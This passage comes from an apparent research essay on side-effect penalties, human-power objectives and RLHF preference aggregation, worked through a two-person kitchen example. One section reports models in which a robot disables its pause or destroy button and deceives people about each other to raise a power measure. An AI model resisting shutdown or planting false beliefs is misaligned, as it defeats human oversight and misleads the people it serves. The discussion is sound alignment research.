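The discount factor γᵣ sets how much the future counts, η makes the robot prefer steady power to fluctuating power, and ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. The robot maximises L only softly, so it chooses better actions more often but not always. According to the announcement of Heitzig's talk at the GSAI Seminar (2025), full maximisation would come with a "guarantee" against disempowering humanity. That guarantee would hold only relative to the robot's world model and this definition of power, and soft maximisation allows for mistakes in both.

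Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the measure as a constraint, which brings it closer to a side-effect penalty. The robot would pursue some other aim, but L would not be allowed to fall over time or drop below its starting value. They note that there may be no action that satisfies this. In a second version, with ρ at 1, the robot assists its current user and may take an action only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\ \le\ \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

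The left side measures the expected long-term lack of power after the action. The right side is what that lack would be if aggregate power stayed at today's level forever, so today's level is the baseline.

With two goals for Ana and one for Ben, P is about −0.58 before the robot acts, and all three actions lower it. If the losses were permanent, the constraint would forbid the job however valuable it was, whereas a penalty would allow the job if it were valuable enough.

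The constraint also applies only to the aggregate, so one person's gain can offset another's loss. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The robot may permanently take half a bit from Ana if it raises Ben to about 1.8 bits. A designer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each person, but that would make it even more likely that the robot could not act at all.

### People first or time first

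L compares people at each moment and then adds up the results over time. P is anonymous, so it doesn't depend on which person has the power. If either Ana or Ben has 2 bits every evening and the other has none, L is the same whether the robot always favours Ana or alternates between them.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham give the alternative order, which calculates each person's lifetime power first and then combines the results across people. Over two evenings without discounting, with ξ at 2 and both η and ρ at 1, alternating now scores −1.6 and favouring Ana both times scores −2.1. With ξ at 1, the two plans would still tie.

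They prefer the first order for practical reasons. It measures present power, which is useful for comparing generations or humans with AI systems. It provides a reward that a learning algorithm can use at each step, supplies the baseline in the constraint, and matches common practice in the economics of growth and climate. These reasons are strongest for large populations that change over time. For a robot that serves the same household every evening, the alternative order is better because it keeps a running total of Ben's own losses.

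### Buttons and false beliefs

A robot that counts its own help as part of human power has a reason to stay in existence. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In their numerical example, one person has an effective 100 goals with the robot's help and fewer without it. At each step, if the buttons work, the person pauses the robot with probability 0.01 and destroys it with probability 0.01. The robot disables both buttons only if the person would have about one goal or fewer without it. Otherwise it disables only the destroy button, because destruction would remove its help permanently. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.001, the robot leaves both buttons working if the person would have about 92 goals or more without it.

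In the model, people press the buttons at a fixed rate, whether or not the robot is working properly. This omits the main reason for a destroy button, which is that the robot may be faulty. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or start to reduce human power, but they don't work out whether it would then leave the destroy button on. They also say it isn't clear that refusing destruction is undesirable when it preserves human power. That argument depends on the robot's own estimate of how useful it is, which someone who wants to destroy it may doubt. Using the measure as a constraint might not help, since a working destroy button can lower expected long-term power and so violate the constraint.

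The robot may also mislead people about each other. In another example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a 1/3 chance. If the robot makes each expect the other not to cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum inside the formula for P falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham propose an extra term that penalises such false beliefs.

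### Experiments so far

The evidence for the objective is mostly theoretical. The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from their goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing what someone wants. But the gridworld had only one person, so the experiment didn't test the between-person rule. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

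*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, comes closer to testing how an AI system should combine people's interests. Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the others' paths, and it was rewarded in training only for helping the user. The study measured empowerment, which is how much information a person's next three actions give about the state that follows. If the bystander ends up in the same place whatever they do, their empowerment is zero. The bystander's loss was how much lower their empowerment was with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

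Yang and colleagues tested 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each kind with two objectives. The bystander lost empowerment both most often and least often with the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. This happened in 96% of layouts when the assistant tried to infer the user's goal, and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to remove interference with the user's goal, while the empowerment-maximising one already expected the bystander to move around.

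In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. The measure counts this as a loss because its baseline is an assistant that acts randomly, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the measure would show no loss. A designer who uses the measure as a penalty therefore also has to decide whether the robot owes bystanders help.

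Yang and colleagues then tried a between-person rule, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Switching to the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The measure doesn't use a list of possible goals, so the experiment tests only the between-person level, and it didn't include a worst-off rule. Yang and colleagues also note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and that with several bystanders the assistant would need to know which actions each of them can take.

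## Recognising a penalty that has mixed the two levels

A designer who adopts someone else's penalty, or learns one from data, may not know whether it keeps people and possible goals separate. The designer can test this by changing the inputs and observing the output. Some changes should leave the penalty unchanged, and others should alter the robot's choice in a predictable way.

### More entries, more influence

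The simplest mistake is to average all the losses in the list with equal weights, as code does when it loops over the value functions and takes the mean. Ana has two entries and Ben has one, so she gets two thirds of the influence, even though the result looks neutral.

| Action | Sum of expected losses | Flat average | Flat average with Ben's entry copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3.67 | 3 |
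| C | 7 | 2.33 | 3.5 |

Under the flat average, the robot chooses C because Ana's two possible goals together get more weight than Ben's. This leaves Ben worse off by 7. He would have done better if the robot had known less about him and listed more possible goals for him.

Copying one entry and splitting its probability between the two copies exposes the mistake. The copy adds no information, so the result should not change. If the designer replaces Ana's coffee entry (probability 0.5) with two identical ones at 0.25 each, the sum of expected losses for A is still 8. A flat average does not use the probabilities, so it counts the copy as an extra entry. Copying Ben's entry instead changes the action selected by the flat average from C to B. B is the right action under the sum rule, but the flat average selects it only because Ana and Ben now have two entries each.

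It is worth copying every entry in turn and comparing the figures as well as the chosen action. Copying the coffee entry changes the averages to 5, 4 and 1.75, but the robot still chooses C, so comparing only the choices would miss the change. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found a similar case in real data. Two pools of annotators often disagreed about which of two answers was better, but their judgments ranked six language models in exactly the same order. With ten models, the same perturbation would have changed the order with probability 0.86.

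### Veto by an unlikely goal

A flat worst-case rule passes the copying test because a copy can't change the largest number in a list. It fails when the probabilities change. Suppose the robot learns that Ana almost never drinks coffee. Each cell in this table gives the figures for A, B and C in that order.

| Chance that Ana wants coffee | Flat worst case | Sum of expected losses |
|---|---|---|
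| 50% | 8, 5, 7 | 8, 6, 7 |
| 1% | 8, 5, 7 | 4.08, 6, 7 |
| 0% | 4, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 7 |

At 1%, the flat rule still picks B, as the worst-case rule did when the robot considered only Ana. The sum of expected losses favours A. The worst-off rule also favours A if the robot applies it to expected losses, because the largest expected loss to any one person is 4 under A, compared with 5 and 7 under the other options. Concern for whoever loses most therefore doesn't explain the choice of B.

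In the worst-case version of the flat reward by Alamdari and colleagues, a goal with a one-in-a-million probability counts as much as a nearly certain one, and stops counting only when its probability reaches zero. The designer can therefore lower one goal's probability to zero in steps and look for a jump. Under expected loss, A's figure falls gradually from 8 to 4, whereas under the flat worst-case rule it stays at 8 until the probability reaches zero, then drops to 4.

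A jump doesn't prove a mistake, because the designer may have chosen a worst-case rule for Ana on purpose. One way to check for mixing is to replace the rare goal with a rare person. Suppose a hundred people use the kitchen and only Carla wants coffee. The worst-off rule should choose B to protect her, however few people share her taste. If there is instead a 1% chance that Ana wants coffee, the same rule, applied to each person's expected loss, should choose A. A flat worst-case rule chooses B in both cases.

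### People treated as guesses

The reverse mistake is to put a probability distribution over people who all exist. Suppose ten people share the kitchen, and an action ruins one person's shelf, which is a loss of 10 for that person. With a uniform distribution over the ten value functions, the expected loss is 1. The penalty would be the same for a single user with a 10% chance of losing 10. If the action is worth 2 to the robot, the robot takes the action in both cases, even though someone in the shared kitchen is certain to lose 10.

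The figure also falls to 0.1 if the household gains ninety people who lose nothing. A quick check is therefore to add an unaffected person to the list and see whether the figure falls. It should not, because that person's arrival does nothing for the one whose shelf is ruined.

Worse errors follow when the robot learns something. Suppose it starts with weights of 1/4 for coffee, 1/4 for tea and 1/2 for Ben, which lead to the right choice, B. Then it sees someone reach for the coffee. Only the coffee entry predicts this, so a robot that treats the weights as one probability distribution sets that entry to 1 and the others to 0. This update correctly identifies what Ana wants, but it also drops Ben's losses from the calculation. The losses are now 8 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the robot chooses C. With Ben included, the correct totals are 12, 6 and 7, so it should have stayed with B.

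The general test is to reveal everyone's goals to the robot. If the entries were guesses about one person's goal, only the true one remains and there is nothing to trade off. With Ana and Ben, a conflict should remain, because Ana is still better off under C and Ben under B even after the robot knows that Ana wants coffee. If the penalty no longer shows this conflict, it has left out one of the two people.

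### Misjudged questions

The robot should work out how much an answer would help before it asks anyone a question. If it doesn't ask, its lowest total is 6, from action B. If Ana names her drink first, the robot can choose B for coffee, with a total of 6, or A for tea, with a total of 4. Asking therefore lowers the expected total by 1, to 5.

A robot that reads all three entries as one person's equally likely goals expects far more from the answer. Without asking, it expects a loss of 2.33 under C. It thinks that an answer would let it choose an action with no loss if the goal is either drink, or B, with a loss of 1, if the goal is the one that is really Ben's. The average loss would then be 0.33, so the robot expects the question to reduce the loss by 2, or 86%, while the true figure is 17%. If answering causes Ana a loss of 1.5, the robot shouldn't ask, but this one will. The whole reduction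 it expects depends on Ana giving Ben's goal as her answer, which she can't do, because C already has no loss for either drink. When she says "coffee", the robot considers only the coffee entry, picks C, and causes Ben a loss of 7.

A robot with the opposite confusion asks too few questions. If it mistakes the coffee drinker and the tea drinker for two people, the totals are 12, 11 and 7, so it chooses C and has no apparent reason to ask anything.

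The test is to give the robot a household whose goals it already knows, with coffee for Ana, tea for Carla and Ben's goal as before. Asking about their goals cannot help, so the expected saving from asking should be zero. A robot that treats the three people as one person whose goal is uncertain still expects to save 2.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives some sign of this problem in practice. It tested algorithms that choose which pairs of behaviours to ask about. When one simulated judge answered, the paper's own method matched or beat the others on most of 12 control tasks. When a crowd of real people answered, no algorithm did better by choosing its questions than by asking at random. The paper suggests that the crowd held several distinct sets of preferences, which the algorithms couldn't represent. It didn't test that explanation,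 and all the methods fitted the crowd's answers poorly.

### Borda count

That crowd is typical of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many annotators compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard method assumes that everyone's choices come from a single set of scores plus noise:

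$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

The formula does not identify the annotators. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model. They proved that a reward model that can score each option independently, trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks options by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average.

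Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central identity back to the mathematician Zermelo and give a short proof. When the scores best fit the data, each option's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. The observed rate is the Borda count, and the predicted rate rises with the option's score, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

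Suppose the robot has no loss figures and learns from a log of choices between pairs of actions. Half of Ana's choices come from days when she wants coffee. If she and Ben choose equally often, B beats A in three quarters of the choices between them (all of Ben's, and Ana's on coffee days) and beats C in half (Ben's). If comparing B with itself counts as half a win, B's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.58.

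| Action | Sum of expected losses | Borda count, equal answers | Borda count, Ana answers twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| B | 6 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| C | 7 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone gives the same number of answers, Borda count and the sum rule select the same best action. When Ana answers twice as often, Borda count selects C, as the flat average did, because people are again counted unequally, this time according to how often they fill in the log.

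Borda count also doesn't account for how much people lose. If Ana lost 7 under B for either drink instead of 5, the totals would be 8, 8 and 7, and C would be best. But every comparison would come out as before, so the reward model would still rank B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks its customers to rate a chatbot for college applicants. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which is a slight convenience for most applicants and a serious loss for those who need the money.

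Majorities winning is only part of the trouble. In another of their examples, one option is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, a second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and a third is worth 2 to everybody. A majority prefers the first option to each of the others, and it also has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2. Yet the second option has the highest Borda count (0.60, against 0.57 for the first and 0.33 for the third), because 90% of people prefer it to the third.

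Someone who understands the rule can exploit it. Suppose Ana and Ben answer equally often, and Ana claims to prefer A to B even on coffee days. A's Borda count rises to 0.54 and B's falls to 0.50. The robot switches to A, which lowers Ana's expected loss from 5 to 4 and raises Ben's loss from 1 to 4.

Pooling doesn't harm the ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count then orders the options by expected value. The kitchen example doesn't meet this condition, because Ana's taste changes her loss under A by 8 but not her loss under C.

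### Copies of options

The copying test has a counterpart here that copies options instead of goals. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard RLHF method isn't robust to adding near-duplicate options. Suppose the log in which Ana answers twice as often gains two more versions of action A that differ only in which cloth the robot uses. B does well against A and is now compared with three versions of it, so B's Borda count rises to 0.57 while C's falls to 0.53. B replaces C in first place even though nobody's preferences have changed.

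The paper's remedy is to give less weight to options that closely resemble others. Halpern and colleagues explain that this depends on a measure of similarity, which someone has to choose. The remedy also doesn't help with goals or people, since a designer could remove every duplicate action from the log and still count Ana twice.

### Helpful and harmless in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a dataset of chatbot answers in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could predict from the question which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a conflict is hidden, but not how common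 hidden conflicts are in ordinary datasets.

They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's restrictions. They also measured how well each model predicted human judgments of helpfulness on harmless questions.

Besides the standard method, they tried two versions of distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. One learns a mean and a variance, and the other learns probabilities for ten fixed scores. In the cautious variants, they judged each answer by the score at the bottom 1% of its range.

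| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

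Both versions that learned a range of scores resisted jailbreaks less well than the standard method until Siththaranjan and colleagues added the cautious rule. The ranges did reveal the conflict, though. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness data and 77% with harmlessness data, but only 53% with both.

The cautious rule is close to a worst-case rule. It works here because both standards apply to every answer, so an answer that fails badly on either one is a bad answer. But hidden context, as Siththaranjan and colleagues define it, also covers differences between annotators, changes from one day to the next, and errors in one person's judgment. Judging by the bottom 1% protects a small minority if the wide range comes from distinct people, but it lets an unlikely goal rule out an answer if the range comes from one person's wavering.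 The method can detect that something is missing from the data, but the designer has to find out what it is before choosing a rule.

### Reward models for an average user

Many recent papers object to pooling because the resulting reward model doesn't describe any actual person. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0 to 100 scale differently, so a pooled model fits an average rater who doesn't exist. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that such a model can't distinguish a question everyone agrees on from one that splits people evenly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, expects pooled training to average out rare but important preferences and to reward annotators who label strategically.

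Picking a single winner can hide how acceptable the other responses are. On the 107 questions in Chua and colleagues' data, response A won 57 times, B 36 times and C only 14 times. But if we count every response that two of the three judges accepted, the totals are 79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C, so C was nearly as acceptable as the others. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so how much of this would carry over to one is an open question.

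Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much pooling can lower the average utility of all users, which is the least demanding standard. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users mostly pick the better option, with a parameter β setting how reliably they do so. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

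If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5 the exact bound is about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method reaches only 40% of what was possible. For large β, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the policy that holds up best in pairwise votes against any other, achieves the lowest guarantee, and RLHF has at least twice that distortion. When developers also keep the model close to its earlier version, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded. These are worst cases over all populations, and distortion may be lower in real ones. But even a designer who wants only the sum rule can't count on getting it from pooled comparisons.

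Using a single formula for all options can cause another problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can rank the answer every annotator prefers below the alternative, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. A penalty learned in this way could favour an action that is worse for both Ana and Ben.

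### Disagreement read as uncertainty

Some reward models record disagreement but treat it as a lack of knowledge, which mistakes different people for different guesses about one goal. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the usual statistical model assumes there is one fixed reward function, the labels contain random noise, and any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from not knowing enough. These assumptions suit uncertainty about which drink Ana wants. They don't suit a difference between Ana's and Ben's goals, because no amount of data will show that one of them has the wrong goal.

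*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses reward models that give each answer a mean and a standard deviation, and treats disagreement between annotators as the signal for uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, where the agent gives a reward less weight if human annotations of it vary widely. If Ana and Ben annotated the kitchen, this agent would discount action C, under which one of them loses nothing and the other loses 7. It would apply the same discount if Ana alone were equally likely to lose 0 or 7, although in that case it could ask her which.

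*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) comes closer to the two-level structure because it keeps a separate probability distribution over each user's preferences. This separates uncertainty about what Ana wants from differences between her and Ben. The method predicts one user's choices at a time, so a designer would still have to add a rule for aggregating across people.

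### How far this carries over to penalties

The Borda theorem doesn't apply directly to attainable utility preservation or to the considerate rewards of Alamdari and colleagues. Those formulas average numbers, so a loss of 8 counts for more than a loss of 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained on numerical utilities, with the same hidden context, learns the expected value. The theorem becomes relevant when the value functions come from pooled comparisons, or when a language model trained on such comparisons supplies the scores. The mixing then happens inside what looks like a single value function, before the penalty is computed, so grouping the entries by person can't undo it.

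Gârbacea's proposed remedy carries over only in part. A chatbot can give short answers to one user and long ones to another, but Ana and Ben share one kitchen, so the robot leaves it in the same state for both. Learning a separate value function for each of them is necessary, but those functions are only the input to the between-person rule.

It also requires data that developers often don't keep. *Whose Gold?* set out to compare groups of annotators on a well-known dataset, HelpSteer2, but couldn't because the published scores don't identify the annotators. The paper found that datasets with separate labels for each annotator are scarce.

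### Varying people and goals separately

*PrefMoE* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It trained reward models for simulated robots on the same total number of comparisons from between 10 and 100 annotators. Reward models with a single way of representing behaviour got worse as the number of annotators grew. One method filtered out suspicious labels as errors, but this helped little because the labels came from people who wanted different things. A model made of several specialised parts was hardly affected. With 10 annotators, it performed about the same as the most sensitive single model, so a small pilot study would have missed the problem. The experiment varied the number of people but not how many goals each might have, and it did not involve side effects.

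Existing side-effect experiments tend to vary either the number of possible goals or the number of people. The gridworlds of Alamdari and colleagues contain up to six agents, but none has several people who each have several possible goals. Heitzig and Potham's key-and-door test had many possible goals but one person. Yang and colleagues had a user and a bystander but no list of goals. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does test current language-model agents, but it counts unauthorised changes and doesn't record how the losses are spread across people.

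A suitable experiment would keep every loss the same and change only which person bears it. The nine numbers from the kitchen example are enough for this. The table uses the expected loss for each person and applies the worst-off rule across people.

| Who holds the three columns | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with three equally likely goals | 4 | 3.67 | 2.33 | C |
| Ana with two possible goals, Ben with one | 4 | 5 | 7 | A |
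| Three people with one goal each | 8 | 5 | 7 | B |

A two-level penalty chooses a different action in each row. A flat penalty with fixed weights receives the same inputs in every row, so it must make the same choice all three times, and at least two of those choices will be wrong by this standard. Someone could run this test without access to the agent's code, for example by describing the three kitchens to a language-model agent, with the same losses each time, and seeing whether its choice depends on who bears them.
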